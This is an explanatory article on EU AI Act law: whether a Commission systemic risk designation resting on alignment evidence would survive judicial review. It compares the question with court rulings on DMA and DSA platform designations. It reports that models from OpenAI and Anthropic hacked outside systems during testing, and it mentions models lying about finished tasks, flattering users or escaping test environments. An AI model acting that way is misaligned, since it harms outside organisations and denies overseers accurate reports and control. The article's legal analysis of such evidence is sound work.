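# Would an EU systemic risk designation based on alignment evidence survive judicial review?

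## What is a systemic risk designation, and how can a provider challenge it?

A systemic risk designation is a decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that a particular general-purpose AI model presents systemic risk. The Commission's power to make one comes from the Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment tools or chatbots. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained models underneath many of those products, and puts extra duties on companies whose models present systemic risk. Some models fall into that group automatically, without a designation. If the Commission does designate a model, the company concerned can ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

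As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on a designation, and the Commission is not known to have made one, so it is an open question whether a designation based on alignment evidence would survive judicial review. Any answer is an inference from the text of the Act and from how the courts have handled expert evidence in other fields. Alignment evidence here means tests or incidents showing that a model can do dangerous things or tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users.

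### How a model acquires the status

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, whether or not it is based in the EU.

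Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of the harms, including cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, dangers to their fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

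A model can acquire systemic risk status without a Commission decision. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). The Commission can change that threshold by secondary legislation. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of this part of the Act, includes the legislators' explanation that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

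When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its systemic risk status.

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model as presenting systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the size of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. According to the recital that Hannes Snellman reproduces, it should make an overall assessment of those criteria. Article 52(1) also lets the Commission designate a model if it becomes aware that the model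 presents systemic risks and the provider has not notified it.

A provider caught by the compute presumption has to rebut it, while a provider facing a designation can wait for the Commission to make its case and then challenge that case. Alignment evidence would therefore seem to matter most for a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations, perhaps a small one trained very efficiently or on the outputs of a larger model. For a model far above the threshold, the Commission would seldom need a designation, and a provider that got one annulled would still face the presumption. No court has confirmed this reading, but it is hard to read Articles 51 and 52 together in any other way.

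The Commission can gather evidence by requesting documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. However, the power to evaluate a model in order to investigate systemic risks expressly covers models "with systemic risk", and a model awaiting designation is not yet classified as one. For other models, the Act provides for evaluations to check compliance when the answers to information requests are insufficient. A qualified alert from the panel also allows the Commission to use its investigative powers to assess the matter raised.

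Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights set out in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance of products. Under that regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds of its decision and tell the company what remedies it has. Before deciding, it must give the company at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases.

The EU legislature amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows no change to the designation procedure in Article 52.

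### What the status costs a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other things. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
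- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A provider may rely on an EU code of practice to show that it complies with the Act. Developers of open models have more to lose from systemic risk status than others, because it ends their exemptions from several documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. The Act grants those exemptions to developers who release their models under a free licence with the weights public.

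The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A company that sells to banks or hospitals may object to being listed as much as to the paperwork.

A designated provider can be fined under Article 101 if it then intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, though the designation itself carries no fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

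Under Article 52(5), the provider can ask the Commission to reassess its decision, but no earlier than six months after the designation. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### The route to court

A provider can challenge a designation by bringing an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU's General Court hears the case first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals. The defendant would be the Commission, even if the AI Office had done all the work, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence.

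A provider has two months from notification of the decision to bring the action, and the court's rules add ten days for distance. That deadline passes well before the six-month wait for reassessment ends. A provider that believes the designation was wrong from the start has to sue within that time, because reassessment is open only to providers with something new to show.

Article 263 lists four grounds:

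- The Commission lacked competence, meaning that it had no power to take the decision.
- It infringed an essential procedural requirement, for instance by failing to give adequate reasons.
- It infringed the Treaties or any rule of law relating to their application, which includes the AI Act itself.
- It misused its powers by pursuing an aim other than the one for which it holds them.

A dispute about test results would mostly depend on two concepts from the courts' case law. A manifest error of assessment is a mistake so serious that the evidence cannot plausibly support the authority's complex technical judgment. A provider does not establish one merely by producing an expert who disagrees. The duty of care requires the authority to examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially before it decides. A provider can invoke this duty if the Commission overlooked an important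 result or never checked a doubtful one, even if a proper examination might have supported the same conclusion.

The General Court judges a decision on the facts and law as they stood when the Commission adopted it, even if a better test appears a few months later. The Commission therefore could not justify a weak designation with evaluations it ran after the provider sued. The provider also could not overturn a sound designation by showing that it had since made the model safer, though that might be a good reason for reassessment.

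The losing party can appeal to the Court of Justice, again within two months and ten days, but only on points of law. The Court of Justice does not reassess the evidence unless the General Court distorted it, so in practice any argument about the quality of a model evaluation has to be won in the General Court.

Challenging the designation in court does not suspend it. The case may take years, and the provider must perform its Article 55 duties throughout unless the President of the General Court orders a suspension. The provider would have to show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the courts rarely treat financial loss as irreparable.

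If the provider wins, the court declares the designation void, and in principle the law treats it as never having existed. The court does not decide for itself whether the model presents systemic risk. The Commission has to comply with the judgment, and it may designate the model again if it can fix the defect, for example by hearing the provider properly or running the missing test. For fines, however, the Act gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine themselves.

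### Capability and propensity

Alignment evidence comes in two kinds. One is capability evidence, which concerns what a model can do. For example, if testers tell a model to break into a replica of a company's network and it succeeds, they learn that it can carry out such an attack, but not whether it would do so unasked.

Propensity evidence concerns what a model tends to do. Suppose testers give a model an ordinary programming task and it breaks into another company's server to find the answer. The model's hacking skill matters less here than its use of that skill without being asked, and possibly against its instructions.

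Real incidents tend to mix evidence of capability with evidence of propensity. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement in July 2026 that its models had independently hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. The break-ins are fairly direct evidence of capability. What they show about propensity depends on what the testers had told the models and what the models could infer about their surroundings. The distinction matters legally because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities but does not mention propensities.

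### Where enforcement stands

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's FAQ.

The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office thus already treats some models as posing systemic risk. No designation is publicly known, so these models presumably acquired that status through the compute presumption and their providers' own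 notifications.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but they did not all get the same questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety and security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In that article, the figure of more than 30 refers to questions about copyright. The safety questions ask how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Answers about outside evaluators could end up in a designation file, though nothing suggests that the Commission asked for that purpose.

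These requests are a preliminary step that, according to The Star, comes before any formal investigation into whether companies comply. The Commission has not named the recipients. Its scientific support is also new. In late July, it announced that the 60-member scientific panel had recently held its first meeting, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a role that includes model testing and evaluation. The Commission did not mention a designated model in that announcement.

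## Does the AI Act allow a designation based on alignment evidence?

The Act very probably allows the Commission to designate a model because tests show that it has dangerous capabilities. It is much less clear that the Commission can designate one because of how it tends to behave, since neither the definition of systemic risk nor the designation criteria mention propensities. A provider could therefore defeat such a designation by arguing that the Act doesn't permit it, even if nobody disputed the test results.

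### When the evidence would decide a case

If a model is below the compute threshold, the Commission's evidence may consist mostly of tests or incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the only route to designating such a model is Article 52(4), which ties the Commission to the criteria in Annex XIII. The last sentence of Article 52(1) looks like a more convenient basis for a decision about bad behaviour, because it mentions only a model "presenting systemic risks" that the provider has not notified. But under the guidelines, Article 52(1) covers only providers that breached their duty to notify, and at present only a compute threshold triggers that duty. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU courts can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement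 on the guidelines.

For a model above the threshold, alignment evidence matters if the provider tries to rebut the presumption. The provider should submit benchmark results, measured or forecast, to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission then decides whether those arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a demanding test that the General Court has applied to a large platform under a different law. Suppose a provider submits mediocre benchmark scores, and the Commission responds with a test in which the same model, using better tools, broke into a well-defended network. If the Commission rejected the provider's arguments and the provider challenged that decision in court, the judges would review much the same evidence as in a designation case.

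Even if the Commission accepts a rebuttal, it can designate the model later under Annex XIII. So a serious incident could lead the Commission to designate a model trained with far more than 10^25 operations.

Evidence of good behaviour is less useful to a provider. The European Commission considers that mitigations, existing or planned, do not take a model with high-impact capabilities out of the systemic risk category. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests presumably counts as a mitigation. A provider's lawyers might argue that if good propensities cannot take a model out of the category, bad ones should not put it in. That is a decent argument, but the Commission could reply that users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards, so it makes sense to give little credit for good behaviour while still taking bad behaviour seriously.

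Alignment evidence could also matter when a provider asks for reassessment under Article 52(5). The easiest new reason to prove might be that other models have overtaken the designated one. High-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models, and at the current pace six months is long enough for a leading model to fall some way behind. A provider that had retrained its model to behave better would find its case harder to make if the Commission treated mitigations as it does in rebuttals. The Commission also has discretion over whether to reassess.

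### What counts as equivalent

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) sets out high-impact capabilities but no impact, so it is unclear what a model's impact must be equivalent to. Recital 111 instead compares the model's capabilities or impact with those "captured by the set threshold", presumably those of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

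This could matter a great deal because the threshold is old. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, dates it to 2023 and reports that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. Under the recital, the Commission might only have to show that a small model performs as well as the weaker models above the threshold, whereas the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced ones.

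A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The Commission would still have one good textual argument for the lower bar. A model that matches the leading models already has systemic risk status under point (a), without any decision, so point (b) would add little on capabilities if "equivalent" also meant matching them. The Commission would be safer not relying on that argument and instead running the same tests on the model and on the current leading models.

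The Act also leaves open how broad the equivalence has to be. The definition does not require a model to match all the capabilities of the most advanced models, so one that matches them only at finding software vulnerabilities might qualify. But according to recital 111, the tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of capabilities and risk. A single hacking test is not a strong predictor of generality, so the Commission would do well to add some general benchmarks.

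### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII contains seven criteria. The table shows which of them alignment evidence could help establish. Its last two columns are inferences from the annex's wording, as published on the AI Act website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

| Criterion | Capability test | Propensity finding |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | No | No |
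| (b) Quality or size of the training data | No | No |
| (c) Training compute, or proxies such as cost, time or energy | No | No |
| (d) Types of input and output (biological sequences, for example), and the state of the art for each | Partly, by comparing the model with the state of the art | No |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Yes | Perhaps, through autonomy |
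| (f) High impact on the internal market due to reach, which the Annex presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No | No |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No | No |

Most of the Annex concerns facts that behavioural tests cannot establish. Under its opening words, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the Commission "shall take into account" all seven criteria. A decision that relied on a hacking test and ignored the other criteria would therefore be open to challenge. But the Annex does not weight the criteria or require a model to meet all of them, and the Commission can obtain most of the missing facts through an information request.

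The European Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, although it describes its thinking about AI agents as preliminary. A designation based mainly on capability tests therefore seems lawful if the Commission has at least considered the other criteria.

"Level of autonomy" is the closest the Annex comes to mentioning propensity. The phrase could mean that a model can work for hours without human help, or that it pursues goals nobody gave it. The Annex lists autonomy as something to consider in "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", which favours the first reading. Even so, a propensity finding can prove a capability, because a model that breaks out of its test environment when nobody asked it to must be able to do so.

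Other kinds of misalignment, such as lying about having finished a task or flattering users, need no special skill and also occur in much weaker models. They are real failures of alignment, but they provide almost no evidence about autonomy or any of the other criteria.

### Does misaligned behaviour count by itself?

On a strict reading, the Act does not allow a designation based on alignment evidence. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models' capabilities, Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent capabilities or impact, and under recital 111 systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". On this reading, propensity evidence would be relevant only where it also proved a capability.

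Anyone arguing for a broader reading would start with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on safety and public security. A model's tendency to ignore instructions makes some of those effects easier to foresee. Recital 110 more explicitly lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the danger of models copying themselves among the risks that need attention. It also lists autonomy and reliability among the factors that influence systemic risk.

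The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also supports the broader reading. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that the Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code also treats propensities, including misalignment with human intent, as a source of systemic risk alongside capabilities.

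These texts give the Commission only limited support. Recital 110 describes systemic risks without changing the criteria for designation. The Code sets out what providers should do once their models have systemic-risk status, and doesn't affect which models get it. The Code also keeps the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, so even loss of control qualifies only if it is specific to those capabilities.

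An argument by Hacker and colleagues gives propensity evidence a more useful role. They say that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk status, because if capabilities alone were enough, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would have the status despite posing no systemic risk. In their view, the model must also present a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). That risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the products that other companies build on the model.

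The wording of Article 51(1) suggests that a model need not separately meet the definition of systemic risk, because a model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk if it meets either condition. Article 52(2) supports the opposite reading, since it lets a provider whose model meets the capability condition show that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist, but under its position on mitigations the guardrails example would probably not qualify. A provider would almost certainly argue in court that the definition must also be met. The Commission could protect itself with little effort by making a finding on each element of the definition.

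The word "specific" is the hardest element to interpret. Hacker and colleagues treat a risk as specific to high-impact capabilities if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. If the word referred to whole categories of risk, hardly any risk would qualify, because old models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Nearly every risk would qualify if it only had to be specific to abilities that advanced models share with ordinary ones, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation of this kind but conclude that the Act does not support it.

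Propensity evidence fits best here. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Capability tests mainly show how severe the harm could be, while propensity findings help show how likely it is. If a highly capable model sometimes attacks outside systems without instructions, the Commission can argue that the overall risk is well above that of a weaker model with the same tendency. A high rate of misbehaviour in one model would not be enough, because the Commission would also need the capability evidence and results from weaker models for comparison.

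Hacker and colleagues also criticise the Act because a model can lose its systemic risk status when newer models appear, even if it remains just as dangerous and people use it in the same way. The Commission may therefore be unable to base a designation on a dangerous capability once every mid-range model has it. The Commission also has to show a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues think "market" should cover more than economic interests, because the definition refers to effects on fundamental rights and society. A provider might well argue for the narrower meaning if the evidence consisted of laboratory tests.

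### Alerts and the power to test

Flawed drafting affects how the Commission can gather and use its evidence. Article 90(1) allows the scientific panel to send an alert under point (a) if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or under point (b) if it suspects that a model meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk status. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts under point (a), even though point (b) is the one about classification.

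Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts in general. Recital 113, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 52*, describes alerts about models that "should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk. The narrower reference in Article 52(4) may be a slip, and it is probably harmless because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, using whatever information the panel has sent. But the Commission should name the correct basis in its decision. If the panel has worrying test results, it can also describe them as a concrete risk and send its alert under point (a).

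The limit on testing is more serious. Read literally, Article 92(1)(b) covers only models that already have systemic risk status, so it gives the AI Office no power to demand access to a model to find out whether it should have that status. The Commission might answer that a model with high-impact capabilities has the status automatically, but that argument is circular if the test is meant to find out what the model can do.

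An alert from the panel is a better route, because Article 90(2) then lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including evaluations. An alert under point (a) can concern any general-purpose model, and Article 92(1)(b) refers to investigations that follow such alerts. It would make little sense if the panel could alert the AI Office to an unclassified model that the Office could not then examine. A court would probably accept this reading, although the provider could argue against it from the literal wording.

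Without an alert, the Commission could try using its power under Article 92(1)(a) to check compliance. The obvious duty to check would be the duty to notify, but under the Commission's own guidelines a model below the compute threshold triggers no such duty, so this route looks weak. A model that has crossed the threshold is easier to test, because it keeps its systemic risk status while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and the AI Office can use Article 92(1)(b) in the meantime.

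The Commission does not need Article 92 to test a model that anyone can download or use through a paid interface, but without it the Commission gets less access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights and all the access that the provider's employees have, and require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and it covers evaluations and proceedings for fines but not designations. It does not solve the problem in Article 92, because an implementing regulation cannot enlarge a power that the Act limits. If the Commission compelled access without the power to do so and then relied on the results, the provider would have a strong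 ground for annulment.

### The example of ESM3

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) consider whether the Commission could designate a specialised biology model. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They want the Act's safety duties to apply to ESM3 but conclude that the Act does not currently regulate the model in a meaningful way.

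The first obstacle is that the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model. One of the Act's recitals supports treating ESM3 as one, because it attributes significant generality to models that have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision. But the Commission's guidelines use a different indicative criterion. The model must have used more than 10^23 operations in training and be able to generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also treat models "trained specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as out of scope.

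The guidelines do make an exception for models that don't meet the criterion but are exceptionally general. To use it, the Commission would have to argue that several kinds of protein prediction and design count as a wide range of distinct tasks.

Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type, which suggests that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is probably right, but a language model that can also read protein sequences would fit the example just as well, so the example does not show that the legislators saw a pure protein model as general-purpose.

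The evidence of danger is also weak for a court case. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and that they did not validate them by measurement. Researchers disagree about whether such tools add much to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues report that training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the presumption. Although ESM3 may lead its field, the Act compares a model with the most advanced *general-purpose* models, and ESM3 cannot perform most of their tasks.

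They think designation under Article 51(1)(b) is the easiest short-term remedy, but they would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well. That seems wise, because the EU courts expect an institution to follow its own guidelines or explain why it departs from them. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, which would be more robust but slow. As the law stands, the Commission could far more easily designate a chatbot model with similar biological skills, since nobody could seriously dispute that it was general-purpose.

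### Changing the criteria, or counting users

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a fixed period. It could specify, for instance, that a model's level of autonomy includes how often it exceeds its instructions. That would make a designation based on mixed evidence considerably more likely to survive judicial review.

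A delegated act could not change Article 51(1)(b) or the definition of systemic risk. If the Commission added a criterion that let it designate weak models for bad behaviour alone, a provider could challenge the criterion in the same case as the designation. An amendment also does not appear to be close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and lower priority to the systemic risk criteria.

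A higher compute threshold would make designation more important. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some models would then lose the presumption, and the Commission would have to prove its case if it still considered them dangerous. The Commission can adopt delegated acts that supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. An official benchmark for hacking or biological skills would give it a firmer basis for designation than a test chosen for one case.

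The Commission could instead rely on user numbers, which are much easier to measure than misalignment. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Recital 111 treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission has said in a Q&A that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach.

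The definition of systemic risk still requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but unremarkable model could argue that reach alone is not enough. The number of registered users is also hard to apply to open models, because people can download the weights without registering. An efficient open model with dangerous capabilities could therefore fall below the compute threshold and have few registered users, leaving the Commission to rely on its tests.

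## What have the courts said about designations of large platforms?

The closest precedents for a systemic risk designation are rulings on designations of large platforms, and in most of them the courts upheld the Commission's decisions. But those designations were based on user numbers and company size, which are much easier to prove than a dangerous capability. The rulings therefore help the Commission most when it relies on the compute presumption.

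The Commission made the designations under two laws. One, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), aims to keep digital markets open to competition. It lets the Commission designate a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service if the company has a significant impact on the EU market, the service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and the company's position is entrenched. A company is presumed to meet each condition if it reaches certain numerical thresholds, which for the gateway condition are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

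The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other online harms. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, a tenth of the population, use it each month. The company must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service.

| General Court ruling | Decision in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, T-1077/23, July 2024 | Gatekeeper for TikTok (DMA) | Upheld, appeal pending |
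| Zalando, T-348/23, September 2025 | Very large platform (DSA) | Upheld |
| Amazon, T-367/23, November 2025 | Very large platform (DSA) | Upheld |
| Meta, T-1078/23, June 2026 | Gatekeeper for Messenger and Marketplace (DMA) | Messenger upheld, Marketplace annulled |
| Opera Norway, T-357/24, September 2026 | Refusal to designate Microsoft for its Edge browser (DMA) | Refusal upheld |
| Technius, T-134/24, October 2026 | Very large platform, Stripchat (DSA) | Upheld |

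In July 2026, Apple also lost a challenge over its App Store and iOS operating system, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026).

### What it takes to rebut a presumption

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accepted that it met the DMA's thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, and the company's market value exceeded €75 billion. ByteDance argued that these numbers were misleading because most of its value came from China and its EU turnover was low. It also argued that TikTok had no wider ecosystem of services to lock people in, that many of its users were also on rival networks, and that Meta and Alphabet had copied its format. The General Court (2024) rejected these arguments, noting that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young users in particular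 spent more time on it than on other networks.

*Bytedance v Commission* (2024) matters here mainly because of how strong the General Court said a rebuttal must be. ByteDance thought that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company really is a gatekeeper. The court instead required arguments showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question. A company need not express its arguments in figures, but they must relate directly to the thresholds.

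The court did find mistakes in the Commission's reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that the Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. The designation survived because ByteDance had no evidence that it couldn't use its Chinese wealth to strengthen its position in Europe. It could not have introduced such evidence in court, because the judges do not consider rebuttal evidence that a company did not first give the Commission.

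ByteDance appealed. The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, which hears especially important cases, held a hearing in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi, a legal adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion covers only the parts of the case the court asked him to address. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

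Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard. The competition law scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, quotes Biondi's explanation that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi did concede to companies that the Commission must open a market investigation if their arguments meet the standard. Schrepel points out that the standard has almost no history. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase only in the ByteDance ruling.

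The AI Act uses similar wording. Article 52(2) lets a provider present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. However, Article 52 does not contain the word "manifestly", which the General Court partly relied on to set its high standard. The Commission added that word in its guidelines. Biondi also calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. So a provider could argue that the AI Act sets a lower standard than the DMA, but it would probably gain little, because it would still have to show that its model is an exception.

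Timing could be a bigger problem for providers. Under both laws, the company presents its arguments with its notification, and an AI provider may have to notify before training ends. At that point it may have only forecasts of its benchmark results, and it is hard to show anything with a high degree of plausibility about an unfinished model.

A rebuttal can succeed, as Microsoft's did for its Edge browser. Edge met the thresholds, but the Commission decided after a market investigation not to designate Microsoft for it. Opera Norway, which makes a rival browser, challenged that decision and lost. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59 percent for Google's Chrome and 22 percent for Apple's Safari. The General Court (2026) held that the Commission could compare Edge with its rivals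 in this way, and could also consider Edge's dependence on the Blink browser engine, which limits Microsoft's control over the service.

This helps the provider of a model trained with only slightly more than 10^25 operations. Since the AI Act also relies on comparison, evidence that the model is far less capable than the most advanced ones should count for at least as much as Edge's small share of browsing did.

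The Opera case also shows who can challenge a refusal to designate. Opera could sue because a designation would have forced Microsoft to show Edge users a list of alternative browsers, probably including Opera. A rival AI developer would get no such direct benefit from a designation under the AI Act, and a campaign group would have even less to gain, so both would struggle to bring a case.

### Why the Commission lost on Marketplace

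The General Court annulled only one designation in the table, that of Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people buy and sell goods. The quality of the Commission's evidence mattered most in that case.

Marketplace belonged in the Commission's chosen category only if businesses used it to sell to consumers. Meta did not officially identify which sellers were businesses, so the Commission used a proxy similar to one Meta had used internally. The Commission counted "power sellers", people who posted at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80 percent of them in one category. By that measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users each year from 2020 to 2022.

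On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month per category, and to five for vehicles and property, so nobody could qualify as a power seller any more. Meta told the Commission, but the Commission wrote in its decision that Meta was still introducing the limits. It added that people who stayed within them could still be businesses, depending on the circumstances.

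In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court found two errors in the Commission's decision on Marketplace. First, the Commission had assumed that it only needed to look at the previous three financial years. The DMA prescribes that period for deciding whether a company's position is entrenched, but to decide what kind of service Marketplace was, the Commission had to consider the facts on the day of the decision. Second, the Commission had not explained why Marketplace still had business users when, by the Commission's own proxy, there were none left. Its lawyers argued in court that someone could still post 240 listings a year in one category, but that argument was not in the decision, so it could not make up for the missing explanation.

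The Commission could easily make the same mistake with an AI model. Suppose it relies on a test in which a model completes a cyberattack, and before the decision the provider releases an updated version that can no longer complete the attack in that test. The Commission might have good reasons to go ahead with the designation. For example, testers may be able to undo the change with a little further training, or the old version may still be available to download. The Commission would have to give those reasons in the decision and support them with an analysis of the update. Providers update their models often, and a provider that expected a designation could time an update to cause this difficulty.

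The court annulled the designation without examining Meta's other arguments, so it did not settle whether Marketplace should have been outside the DMA. By then the ruling had little practical importance, because the Commission had already repealed that part of the designation in April 2025, after Meta made further changes.

### Disputes about user numbers

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. Only the other sellers' business makes it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando claimed only about 30 million platform users, which it estimated from the value of the other sellers' sales. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' products, so the General Court (2025) allowed the Commission to count every visitor.

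The Commission could use this reasoning against an AI provider that keeps poor records of its business users. It would be much less useful for establishing a model's capabilities. The 83 million visitors were a measured total, and the only question was how many to leave out. If a provider has never tested whether its model can help make a pathogen, the Commission has no comparable measurement and would have to run the test or find other evidence.

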